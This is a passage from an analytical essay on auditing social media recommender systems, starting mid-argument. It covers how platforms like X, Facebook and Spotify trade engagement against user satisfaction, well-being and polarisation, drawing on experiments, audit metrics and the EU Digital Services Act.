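People followed accounts that broadly reflected their values, but the ranking favoured posts that reflected them less. It gave more prominence to posts expressing conformity to rules, security and tradition, and less to those expressing caring and concern for nature. A second study found the same pattern for Democrats, but a slightly positive correlation for Republicans (0.037).

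Participants also said which values they thought the ranking amplified. They believed it was slightly aligned with their own values, so the misalignment was largely hidden from them.

Epstein and colleagues suggest replies as the cause. Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that matched people's values, but the correlation for Democrats' replies was −0.070. X had weighted replies heavily in 2023, so a few argumentative replies could lead it to show people many more posts they disagree with. The evidence for this is thin, because replies made up 6.8 percent of the recorded engagement, which would be about 65 of the 961 events with value labels, and the study did not test the mechanism causally. Stanford HAI overstates the finding when it reports that people engage more with content they disagree with, since this doesn't hold for likes or reposts.

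X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, gave the explanation some support. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier said the company knew that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". Bier also said that in July 2026 X boosted the reply prediction fifteenfold for friends' posts, which reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. If that is right, the study describes a problem that X had already reduced a month before publication.

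The two audits measured different things, so the slight overall preference for the ranked feed that Milli and colleagues found doesn't necessarily contradict Epstein and colleagues' results. Milli and colleagues asked people about specific tweets, including any that Twitter recommended from accounts they didn't follow. Epstein and colleagues studied only followed accounts and did not ask whether people wanted each post. Someone who ranks security low may still want news about a war, so a feed can depart from people's values without showing them posts they would rather not see.

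*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that reorders users' feeds according to their personal values, with a weight that users set for each one. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, these feeds differed substantially from engagement-driven ones. X could have offered such a feed, but the difference alone isn't enough to determine how much engagement it would have lost.

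### When people's answers and behaviour disagree

A gap between stated and revealed preferences is evidence of a trade-off because the two would order posts differently, and a ranking built for one will usually serve the other less well. But the gap doesn't prove that the company gave up something users value. The current ranking might be poor enough that a better one would raise both engagement and satisfaction. Users might also have answered as the readers they would like to be, and a different question might have produced a smaller gap or none.

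*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) measured this gap among young American adults. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock news feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar posts in an ideal feed. Kim and colleagues counted a gap if someone engaged with a type of low-quality news but gave it no more than one coin.

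Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them more. This fits the view that people click on things they don't value. However, the two tasks differed in that participants could react to all eight posts but had a limited number of coins to divide among them.

Someone who mildly enjoys partisan posts and enjoys science posts twice as much might react to both in the first task and spend every coin on science in the second. They would count as having a gap even though their preferences are consistent. Splitting ten coins evenly among eight posts gives each 1.25, so giving a post one coin is hardly a rejection. A fairer comparison would limit reactions too, or let people rate each post separately.

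The researchers wanted to interview people with a gap, so they excluded the four respondents who didn't have one. Because all 20 people in the final sample had a gap, the study can't establish how common it is.

In the interviews, participants built a news feed from 15 posts for one of three fictional people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Kim and colleagues chose this task to make participants less likely to give answers that would make themselves look good. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did, and trustworthy sources came nearer the top. But people's choices for a fictional reader may reflect what they think others should read more than what they want to read themselves.

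The method also seems to have affected the political results. These feeds had about as much political variety as the engagement ranking, whereas the feed that Milli and colleagues built from people's ratings of tweets in their own timelines dropped many opposing views. Kim and colleagues take their result as a sign that stated preferences need not create echo chambers. Another explanation may be that people find it easier to choose variety for a fictional reader than to want more tweets from their own opponents. The samples and posts also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison which explanation is right.

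Evidence of a gap between what people say they want and what their feeds show them is more convincing when asking about the same posts in several ways produces consistent answers. If people say they want fewer angry posts, give individual angry posts low ratings, and later regret reading them, the gap is harder to attribute to the wording of a question or to people describing what they wish they preferred.

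### Inferring weights from the order of posts

An auditor could also try to work backwards from the order of posts to the weights. With the predictions for Posts A and B from the earlier example, a like weight *L* and a reply weight *R* put B above A only if:

0.04*L* + 0.008*R* > 0.10*L* + 0.004*R*

This simplifies to *R* > 15*L*. Seeing B above A therefore shows that a reply is worth more than 15 likes, but not how much more. The order is consistent with X's 2023 weights and rules out those of August 2026.

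A second pair can set an upper limit. Suppose Post C has a 9 percent chance of a like and a 0.3 percent chance of a reply, and Post D has chances of 3 and 0.5 percent. D ranks above C only if a reply is worth more than 30 likes. If the auditor sees C above D, the reply weight must be between 15 times the like weight, the lower limit from the first pair, and 30 times. More pairs can narrow the range, but not if one post leads on both predictions, since that post would rank first with any positive weights. The auditor also can't learn the absolute size of the weights from the order, because doubling all of them leaves the order unchanged.

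All this requires knowing the platform's predictions, which outsiders normally can't see. Outsiders could estimate these predictions from a post's likes and replies, but those totals combine many viewers, and the platform makes a separate prediction for each viewer. Small errors in the estimates can change the conclusion. If the model had actually given Post B a 1.2 percent chance of a reply instead of 0.8 percent, the same order would show only that a reply is worth more than 7.5 likes.

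Penalties and filters loosen the limit further. If X multiplies Post A's score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow its author, B ranks first whenever a reply is worth more than 7 likes, so the auditor could no longer rule out the August 2026 weights. A real formula may also combine dozens of predictions, so each pair of posts limits a combination of many weights instead of a single ratio.

A less ambitious aim is to identify the general type of recommender system. Guidotti, Patania and colleagues (2025), in *Why am I seeing this?*, tried to identify it from users' behaviour alone. They simulated researchers choosing co-authors under several known recommenders, such as one that suggests the most popular papers. They then trained a model of user behaviour for each candidate recommender and checked which model best predicted the simulated choices. In most cases, the best model was the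 one that assumed the right recommender. The exception was a candidate that used information about the future, which no real recommender has.

This result is promising for auditors who can't see recommendations, but the test used simulated data from academic networks and a short list of candidate recommenders that included the correct one. An auditor's list might not include the system a social media company uses. The method also distinguishes between kinds of recommender, and two versions of X's feed with different reply weights would be much harder to tell apart.

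### Reachability and stability

Observed recommendations can mislead even when an auditor records them perfectly. Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, give the example of an Instagram user who sees only dog videos. The system may have trapped this person in a narrow category, or the person may ignore everything else it suggests. To tell which, an auditor has to ask what the system would recommend if the user behaved differently.

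*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) turns such questions into measurements. The auditor chooses what to change, which outcome to observe and how to express that outcome as a number. For example, an auditor could change a user's ratings, observe the next recommendation and calculate how likely a certain item is to appear.

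Reachability measures how far users can steer their own recommendations:

reachability of an item = the highest probability of the item being recommended, over all permitted changes to the user's history

Suppose a shop assistant has retrained as a nurse but sees almost no nursing jobs on a job site. An auditor considers combinations of up to three changes to the person's searches and profile. If the best combination gives a nursing job a 40 percent chance of being the next recommendation, that job's reachability is 0.4. If suitable jobs exist but no combination raises the chance above 2 percent, the site gives this person little control over what it recommends.

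Stability is how little other users can affect one person's recommendations. To measure it, the auditor changes the data of a limited number of other users and finds the largest resulting change in that person's recommendations. The auditor must decide what counts as a large change, since replacing a husky video with one of another sled dog matters less than replacing it with a political video. If stability is low, a small, coordinated group could change what strangers see.

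Sharma and colleagues also distinguish between past and future reachability. Past reachability concerns what a user would see now if they had rated earlier recommendations differently. Future reachability concerns how they could change what they see through their next several ratings, as the system keeps learning from them. Future reachability is closer to the situation of someone who wants to change their feed today.

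Giving users control over their own feeds (reachability) can conflict with protecting those feeds from other people's influence (stability). A feed that ignored everyone's data would be perfectly stable, but no user could steer it. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, a standard method that describes each user and item with a short list of numbers gave users better reachability but less stability than a neural network that uses the order of past ratings. A company choosing between these methods would be making this trade-off, and engagement data and satisfaction surveys might not reveal it.

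AutoLike can be seen as a rough test of reachability, with likes as the change and sad mental health videos as the outcome. Reachability is defined by the best possible strategy, so any strategy that works sets a lower limit on it. A failure is less informative because another strategy might have worked, as with the account that liked sad videos on any topic and got no more of them than the control. An auditor could also run the test in reverse, starting with a feed full of such videos and counting the skips it takes to get rid of them.

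Stability is harder to test from outside. Akpinar and colleagues assume that the auditor can change the system's training data and then query it, without seeing how it works inside. An outsider with a few automated accounts can change only a tiny part of the data on a platform with hundreds of millions of users, and can't hold everyone else's behaviour fixed while waiting for the result.

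## Experiments that measure what is given up

Milli and colleagues showed that a feed built from users' ratings would have looked different from Twitter's. But nobody used that feed, so they couldn't tell how much engagement Twitter would have lost by switching to it. A randomised experiment can answer this question because it measures both engagement and satisfaction under each ranking, in comparable groups of users.

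### Tracing a frontier with one weight

A test of two rankings gives only two points, and a company that wants to look good can pick a feeble alternative as the second. An auditor learns more by varying one weight in steps. Suppose a video app predicts whether viewers will call a video worth their time and adds the prediction to its score. The company assigns users at random to five groups, gives the prediction a different weight in each and leaves every other setting alone. With made-up figures, the results after six months might be:

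| Weight | Minutes per day | Well-being, all users | Well-being, under-18s | Viewing given up per extra point, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 52 | – |
| 1 | 39.8 | 61.0 | 52 | 0.2 minutes |
| 2 | 39.0 | 61.8 | 56 | 1 minute |
| 4 | 37.0 | 62.2 | 59 | 5 minutes |
| 8 | 34.0 | 62.1 | 59 | No gain |

A company that launches a weight of 1 gives up 0.2 minutes of viewing for a point of well-being but declines to give up a full minute for the next point. It must therefore value a point at between 0.2 minutes and 1 minute of viewing. No exchange rate would justify a weight of 8, because a weight of 4 does better on both measures.

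The averages also hide differences between age groups. Adults get most of their gain at a weight of 1, when under-18s have gained nothing. If one user in ten is under 18, moving from 1 to 4 adds only 1.2 points for the average user but 7 points for under-18s. More generally, Cunningham and colleagues note that an apparent 1 percent change for everyone may be a 10 percent change for a tenth of users. Participants from several platforms at their workshop often saw large differences by age, country or frequency of use, while others thought that most changes affected all groups about equally.

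The second outcome has to be independent of the score. A ranking tuned to predicted "worth your time" answers should improve those answers, so an improvement would mainly confirm that the prediction works. Well-being is a better test because the system isn't trained on it. The company should also survey people who have stopped using the app, since otherwise a feed that drives away its unhappiest users will appear to make people happier.

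Such a design needs many participants because, according to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations within one to six months. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5 percent significance level, a company needs about 15.7/*d*² survey answers in each group, which is 6,300 for an effect of 0.05 and 17,400 for an effect of 0.03. To get the same precision for under-18s alone, the company would have to survey ten times as many users or specifically target under-18s.

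### Engagement and variety on Spotify

Few companies have published an experiment that measures both sides of a trade-off. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, describes one that Spotify ran between April 18 and May 2, 2019, on 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had not previously played a podcast on Spotify. Everyone saw a row of ten suggestions called "Podcasts to Try". Half of the experiment's user groups got the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country. The others got podcasts that a neural network picked for them, based mainly on the music they listened to.

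Personalisation raised the number of podcasts streamed per user by 28.9 percent. To see what happened to variety, the researchers calculated the entropy of each listener's choices across 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime:

entropy = −Σ *s* ln *s*

Here *s* is the share of listening in each category. Someone who hears only comedy has an entropy of 0, and someone who splits their time evenly between comedy and true crime has an entropy of 0.69. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5 percent lower with personalised suggestions. A measure of how much listeners differed from one another also rose by 6 percent.

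However, average entropy across all users rose by 21 percent. People who hear no podcasts score zero, and personalisation increased the number of people who tried one by 36 percent. A company that tracked only this average could have reported that engagement and variety had both improved.

Comparing only those who listened can also mislead, because personalisation changed who listened. Holtz and colleagues therefore used a statistical method to estimate the effects on two groups. People who would have tried a podcast with either set of suggestions lost about 11 percent of their variety and streamed 0.08 fewer podcasts each. People who tried one only because of the personalised suggestions streamed about 1.5 podcasts each. So all the extra engagement came from the second group. On these estimates, Spotify might have done better by giving the two groups different suggestions, if it could have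 told them apart.

The experiment does not establish that anyone was worse off. Holtz and colleagues do not address welfare, and a listener who has found a history podcast they love may not miss comedy. They cite an earlier study of Spotify in which people with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to start paying, but that study was observational. Suggestions also disappeared once a user had streamed or followed a podcast, so the experiment mostly tested users' first choices. When it ended, its effects on both listening and variety quickly shrank, and some vanished.

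### Losses that turn into gains

A/B tests normally run for about two weeks, but an effect can change sign later. Facebook kept a random group of users on a ranking with fewer quality signals, such as those that push down clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. Cunningham and colleagues report that after one month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. The quality signals thus reduced engagement slightly at first and later increased it by more, much as happened at YouTube when it ranked trashy videos lower. An auditor with only the first month's results would have concluded that Facebook was sacrificing engagement for quality.

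Most platforms put substantial weight on quality, and workshop participants generally believed that many quality signals raise long-term retention. The public evidence for this comes from a few cases, mainly at Facebook and YouTube, and companies have more reason to discuss sacrifices that worked than ones that didn't. Several platforms also told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention, while other surveys did not. The review found no clear public evidence either way.

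Some tests measured benefits to users over short periods. When Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12 percent in a 15-day test. Adding a prediction of which posts people would dismiss or dislike raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3 percent and made viral inflammatory posts 8 to 10 percent less common.

Well-being has been much harder to change. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare those who had its new ranking for "meaningful social interactions" with those who had gone without it for six months. General well-being did not differ between the groups. If they were equal in size, the survey would probably have detected an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. The new ranking did increase the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction, by 0.5 percent. Zuckerberg had justified the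 change by its benefits for well-being, so the survey tests his announcement more directly than the memos about falling comments do.

An experiment can show no effect on general well-being and still change something narrower. In an Instagram test, hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 percent but left well-being unchanged. One platform told the workshop that "a narrow scope works." It could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found general well-being difficult to raise. An auditor who expects a particular harm should therefore ask about that harm as well as general well-being.

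### Long-term holdouts and the case for publishing them

The group with fewer quality signals was a long-term holdout. Spotify keeps holdout groups too, and left them out of the podcast test.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) argues that platforms should have to run such tests continuously, exempting a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months. Platforms would publish the aggregate results and submit the experiments to an independent audit. The report also wants them to measure and disclose the harm their recommender systems do to groups at particular risk. This would help reveal harm that an average across all users can hide. Platforms would also disclose their ranking weights and the metrics they use to judge their product teams.

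If such a rule had been in force in 2018, the public would have learned about the missing effect on well-being from Facebook instead of from leaked documents years later. But 12 months may not always be long enough. The effect of Facebook's quality signals changed direction between the first month and the end of the second year, so a one-year test could have ended before the change.

A company could also comply without revealing much. If it measures only visits and viewing time in the holdout, the published results won't show what users lost. A holdout also compares only the current ranking with an old one. It can show that 20 launches together reduced podcast listening by 5.8 percent, but not that the company rejected a better ranking along the way. To expose that trade-off, the company would have to publish the results for the versions it tested and rejected.

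### Chronological feeds in the 2020 election

The best-known experiments on feed ranking came from a collaboration between academics and Meta during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the normal ranking with a chronological feed for randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to take part. About 40,000 people volunteered, according to the news report *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023). The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23.

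| Outcome | Effect of the chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Time spent | About −20% on Facebook, −10% on Instagram |
| Share of posts seen from untrustworthy sources | +70% on Facebook, +20% on Instagram |
| Political content | More on both |
| Uncivil content | Less on Facebook |
| Content from moderate friends and politically mixed sources | More on Facebook |
| Polarisation and political knowledge | No significant change |

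The percentages are from Cunningham and colleagues. Judged by these outcomes, a chronological feed is a poor trade-off. Users spend a fifth less time on the platform, and they see fewer insults but more unreliable sources. This result is little help in judging whether Facebook could have made a better trade-off, because a chronological feed drops every prediction and most quality signals at once. It is only one possible trade-off, and probably a long way from the frontier.

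The null result on polarisation does not rule out a small effect. Cunningham's *Meta 2020 elections experiments* (2023) points out that the estimated effects on affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the other party's supporters, had a margin of error of about 0.03 standard deviations in either direction, so any effect was probably smaller than that. For comparison, affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years.

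Cunningham argues that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times as large as such an experiment would measure. On average, participants had been on the new feed for only about six weeks when surveyed, their friends and families were still on the old one, and Facebook had already cut back on partisan content. An undetected effect of 0.03 standard deviations, multiplied by 20, would come to 0.6, more than half of the 40-year rise. Cunningham still doubts that social media is the main cause, because polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, much of the later growth was among people without internet access, and other countries show no similar trend.

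### The dispute over a moving baseline

The comparison was also complicated by a change to the control condition, Facebook's ordinary feed, halfway through the experiment. After the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed's ranking, known as "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate Meta dataset to track views of more than a thousand news outlets before, during and after this period. The share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24 percent lower from November 3, 2020, to March 8, 2021.

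Guess and colleagues found that users saw 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content with the ordinary ranking than with the chronological feed (equivalent to the 70 percent increase in the table, which uses the ordinary ranking as the baseline). A rough calculation suggests how much the emergency measures could matter. On a scale where the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is 100, the ordinary feed's share is 59. If the measures had cut the ordinary feed's share by 24 percent for the whole experiment, it would have been 78 without them. The ordinary feed would still have had less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but by 22 percent instead of 41.

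The measures covered only a little over half of the experiment, so this is an overestimate. But Bagchi and colleagues note that false stories may have surged after the election, in which case the 24 percent understates the measures' effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently. Bagchi's team used outside ratings of news sites, while Guess's team counted posts from any account with two or more reports against it.

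The original paper did acknowledge that the results might have been different with another ranking as the comparison. Courthouse News reports that the researchers also responded in a letter to *Science*, and that the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said they had not widely discussed the emergency "break-glass" measures. Two of the researchers, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), later defended the collaboration against broader criticism in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*. They agree that companies have too much power over access to data, but reject the charge that the researchers let Meta control how they coded their variables. Their critics replied, in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, that depending on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate, and that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the break-glass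 measures.

The randomisation is still valid despite the emergency changes, and the experiment correctly measured the difference between a chronological feed and Facebook's ranking as it operated that autumn. But readers couldn't know that this ranking was unusual, so they might have credited Facebook's everyday algorithm with filtering that the company later removed. Bagchi and colleagues report that some employees say the company removed it for the sake of growth. If those employees are right, the emergency ranking was the kind of rejected option an auditor looks for, with less misinformation and less growth. Bagchi and colleagues also point out that researchers register their plans in advance but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. A company that knows it is being studied could improve its ranking only during the study.

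### Reranking feeds without the platform's help

Researchers can experiment without the company's help by changing the feed in the user's browser. A browser extension intercepts the posts the platform sends, scores and reorders them, and displays the result (*Reranking Social Media Feeds*, 2024). *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used this method on X during the 2024 presidential campaign.

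A total of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day study. For the first three days, their feeds were unchanged. After that, a language model checked each political post for eight kinds of antidemocratic or hostile content, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged posts that contained at least four. One experiment, with 727 people, moved the flagged posts far down the feeds of half the participants. The other, with 529, added more such posts to the feeds of half.

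| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to flagged posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party (0–100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while scrolling (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The differences in warmth are barely significant. The true effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The emotional effects did not last until the final survey. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

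The preprint and published versions of *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* report different effects on engagement. The preprint found no statistically significant differences in visits, time, likes or reposts. In the published version, according to ScienceBlog, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, although they reacted to a slightly larger share of what they saw. With about 360 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a drop of a few percent, which would matter to X, so the preprint's results don't show that reducing hostile posts leaves engagement unchanged.

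*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger experiment. It tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time, with 9,386 people, from September 2024 to February 2025. Three of the rankings came from a competition among researchers. One added posts from 95 reliable news sources, and another replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. A fourth ranking, chosen by the organisers, moved compassionate and thoughtful posts up and insulting or outraged ones down.

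| | Affective polarisation | Users' experience of the platforms |
|---|---|---|
| All five rankings together | −0.027 | −0.038 |
| Compassionate posts up, insulting posts down | −0.042 | No significant change |
| Added news | −0.044 | −0.068 |
| Posts that defy stereotypes | No significant change | −0.064 |

The effects are given in standard deviations. The combined effect on polarisation is 1.5 degrees on the 100-point scale, about as much as polarisation has risen in two and a half years. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

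The organisers had registered ten main outcomes in advance. If rankings had no effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one result significant at the 5 percent level 40 percent of the time, so the polarisation finding is not secure by itself. All five rankings pointed in the same direction, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they shared one control group. Piccardi's experiment provides better support, since it found a similar effect by a similar method. The organisers' own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, calls the change small. An effect of 0.027 is also within the margin of error of the 2020 experiments, so the two sets of results don't conflict, even though newspapers could report one as "no effect" and the other as a success.

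Time spent fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that not every platform is on the frontier between what is good for society and what is good for business. It is plausible but not proven that X is off that frontier. Every participant had all three feeds changed together, so some may have moved from Facebook and Reddit to X, and X might gain nothing by changing its ranking alone. The lower polarisation also can't be attributed to X in particular. Users reported slightly worse experiences, so the new rankings can't be called better all round if user experience counts as a third objective. The ranking that demoted insults came closest to being better all round, since it reduced polarisation with no detectable harm to user experience.

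Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a two-month experiment on Bluesky, a smaller social network, around an election. Compared with a chronological feed, ranking by engagement increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 percent before the vote and nearly 80 percent after it. A third feed limited the influence of the few extreme users who write a disproportionate share of toxic posts. After the election, people with this feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-ranked feed. Bluesky's users lean left, so the result may not carry over to a network where left and right argue with each other more.

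### Why the results may not scale

In all these experiments, participants' friends and the people who write posts stayed in the old system. If everyone's feed changed, authors would stop writing the posts that no longer spread. Stray and colleagues expect this to increase the benefits, but it could also increase the losses. A person whose provocative posts draw fewer replies may post less, which leaves others with less to read, and an experiment on a few thousand scattered users can't detect that. The platforms' long-running chronological groups also measure the effect on readers but not on authors. A company could get closer to the full effect by changing the feed for whole countries or communities picked at random, though it would then have far fewer units to compare.

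Switching off an algorithm may also not undo its effects. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) reports on an independent experiment that moved people between X's ranked and chronological feeds. The researchers suspected that earlier studies had found no effect on attitudes because first exposure to a ranked feed permanently changes how people behave. Someone who followed dozens of angry accounts because the algorithm recommended them will still see their posts in a chronological feed. If so, a test that removes the ranking for three months would underestimate what people lost when the platform introduced it.

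Duration matters for engagement too. Stray and colleagues argue that users adjust to a new ranking within about three months, so six months should be enough to measure lasting effects. Facebook's holdout gives some reason to doubt this, since it showed opposite effects after one month and after two years.

Outside researchers also don't have access to everything the platform could have shown. An extension can reorder or remove the posts the platform sends, but it can add only posts that the researchers can find elsewhere. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the extension captured the top 30 to 50 posts, which each platform had already chosen for its own purposes. To add hostile posts to people's feeds, Piccardi and colleagues had to take them from other participants' feeds. Even with some additions, the best feed built from 50 posts picked for engagement will usually be worse for users than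 the best feed built from everything available, so these experiments probably overstate how much engagement a platform must give up for a given benefit. The experiments also ran only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones.

An extension also cannot change the objective of the platform's system. While the extension hides hostile posts, the system keeps learning from the user's clicks and choosing new posts to maximise the same score, much as the video app's system learned from the sleep reminders. A platform that adopted the new goal would retrain its models and select different posts from the start. Outsiders can test this only with the company's cooperation. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes one such project, in which Meta employees and outside researchers changed Facebook's ranking so that it responded to volunteers'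 feedback over several months.

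## What the law lets auditors demand and what regulators have found

Researchers can reorder a feed with a browser extension, but they need the company's consent to see its internal tests or change what its system maximises. Regulators don't need that consent. The Digital Services Act (DSA) lets the European Commission demand data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the European Union, and requires those platforms to assess and reduce the harm their recommender systems may do. But no article requires a platform to state how much of one objective it gives up for another, so an auditor has to work that out using duties that lawmakers wrote for other purposes.

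### What each duty can expose

| Article | What the platform must do | What an auditor can learn about a trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Describe its main ranking parameters in plain language | Which signals count, and roughly how they compare |
| 34 and 35 | Assess systemic risks and reduce them | Which harms the company knows about and how it responded |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | Whether the company met its duties |
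| 38 | Offer a feed that doesn't use profiling | What changes when personalisation is switched off |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and approved researchers | Potentially the weights, test results and rejected options |

Under Article 27, a platform must name the criteria that matter most in choosing what people see and give reasons for their relative importance. A company can still change how much one signal counts relative to another without changing its disclosure. Suppose X wrote that it ranks posts by how likely the reader is to like them or reply, and that replies count for more because they take more effort. That statement would have been true in 2023, when a reply was worth 27 likes, and it would still be true if a reply were worth 10, even though the change would move Post A above Post B.

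Publishing the weights would fix that but leave a larger gap. Readers could see how the platform values a like against a reply, but not how much satisfaction it gives up for engagement, because that depends on which other rankings it could have launched. In the earlier example, a company that chose option A over option B gave up 2.5 units of satisfaction for each unit of engagement. Even a complete description of option A's parameters would not include that number.

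Articles 34 and 35 address potential harm to users more directly. They require very large platforms to assess systemic risks at least once a year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors. Platforms must consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks, then adopt reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards. Judging whether a safeguard is proportionate requires weighing the harm it prevents against what is lost by adopting it. Suppose a company's own test found that showing fewer dieting videos in a row made teenagers feel better and reduced viewing by 0.2 minutes a day. The company would struggle to justify rejecting the change, but would have a stronger argument if viewing fell by five minutes a day.

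However, many trade-offs involve no systemic risk. Option A made users more satisfied, but much less so than option B would have. A company that launched option A might not have harmed anyone's health or endangered an election, so it could leave the decision out of its risk assessment.

Outsiders can use the feed without profiling, which Article 38 requires, as a baseline for comparison on their own phones. As with the chronological feeds in the 2020 election experiments, they can learn little from it about rankings that still use predictions about each user but weight them differently. A company also has no commercial reason to make this feed good, and if few people choose it, the company can cite the low uptake as evidence that users prefer the personalised feed.

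Article 40 is the most useful article to an auditor of trade-offs. It lets regulators demand the data they need to check compliance and an explanation of how a recommender system works and how the company tested it. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request non-public data to study systemic risks. Bekavac and Mayer note that the article doesn't exclude source code, though it doesn't mention it either. Few researchers have experience reading source code. Of the 176 algorithm audits in a 2025 review that Bekavac and Mayer cite, only one inspected source code directly, and it examined news apps.

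An auditor looking for a trade-off would learn more from the company's experiments than from its code. The auditor could request the results of every ranking the company tested in the past year, including those it rejected, with their effects on engagement and any survey answers. With those results, the auditor could estimate a range for the weight on satisfaction, as in the earlier example, where the range was 0.2 to 0.4. But a vetted researcher has to connect the request to a systemic risk, and the platform can ask for changes to the request if the data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

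Researchers have had trouble getting even public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the act, partly because X's terms barred researchers from collecting public posts and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The fine also covered X's blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements. Two months earlier, the Commission had made a preliminary finding against TikTok on researchers' access, according to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). Better access would help outsiders observe feeds, but public posts don't include the platform's predictions or test results.

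### Audits that the platform pays for

Article 37 requires each very large platform to hire an independent firm to audit it at least once a year. The firm gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. The Commission's 2023 rules require "reasonable assurance", a financial auditing term for high but not absolute confidence. The largest platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024.

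In these audits, the auditor assesses whether the platform complies with the act. For Article 27, the auditor can check the published description against the system, including whether the parameters it names are the main ones. For Articles 34 and 35, the auditor can examine how the company assessed its risks and whether its safeguards are in place. A platform could pass these checks with either option A or option B, because the auditor is not required to look for a better ranking. A positive opinion is therefore not evidence that the platform has made a good trade-off, or that anyone has measured the trade-off.

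In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) warn of "audit-washing", in which platforms use audits to make their practices look legitimate and avoid responsibility. They feared the act would encourage this because it lacked concrete guidance on how to audit. The Commission's later rules supply some of that guidance, but the platform still chooses and pays its auditor. The act reduces the conflict of interest by forbidding fees that depend on the result and limiting how long one firm can audit the same platform. However, an auditor that hopes to be rehired the next year still has a reason to avoid awkward questions that the rules don't require it to ask.

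Meßmer and Degeling propose building each audit around risk scenarios, in four steps:

1. Study the platform and decide who should take part, such as developers, researchers, lawyers and people the system may affect.
2. Turn each broad risk into specific scenarios and choose the most important.
3. Develop several ways to measure a scenario and pick the best.
4. Analyse the results and publish them in enough detail for others to repeat the work, with recommendations.

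A risk such as harm to "mental well-being" is too vague to test. A scenario specifies who might suffer the harm, what it consists of, which part of the platform is involved and what could follow. In one example, the timeline's recommender system shows a young adult in a personal crisis too much content about self-harm, and more young adults have mental health crises as a result. An auditor can repeat the same scenario a year later or on another platform, and so can also check whether a safeguard has worked.

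An auditor could extend this method to trade-offs by running each scenario under more than one ranking and recording engagement as well as harm. Suppose test users tap "not interested" on ten dieting videos. Their next 100 videos include 20 about dieting under the current ranking, but only 5 under a ranking that penalizes such videos more. A separate test on real users finds that the stronger penalty reduces viewing by 1 percent. The audit could then report what the company gains by keeping the weaker penalty. The results depend heavily on the scenarios chosen in step 2, and an auditor who wants to please the client can choose ones that the platform is likely to pass.

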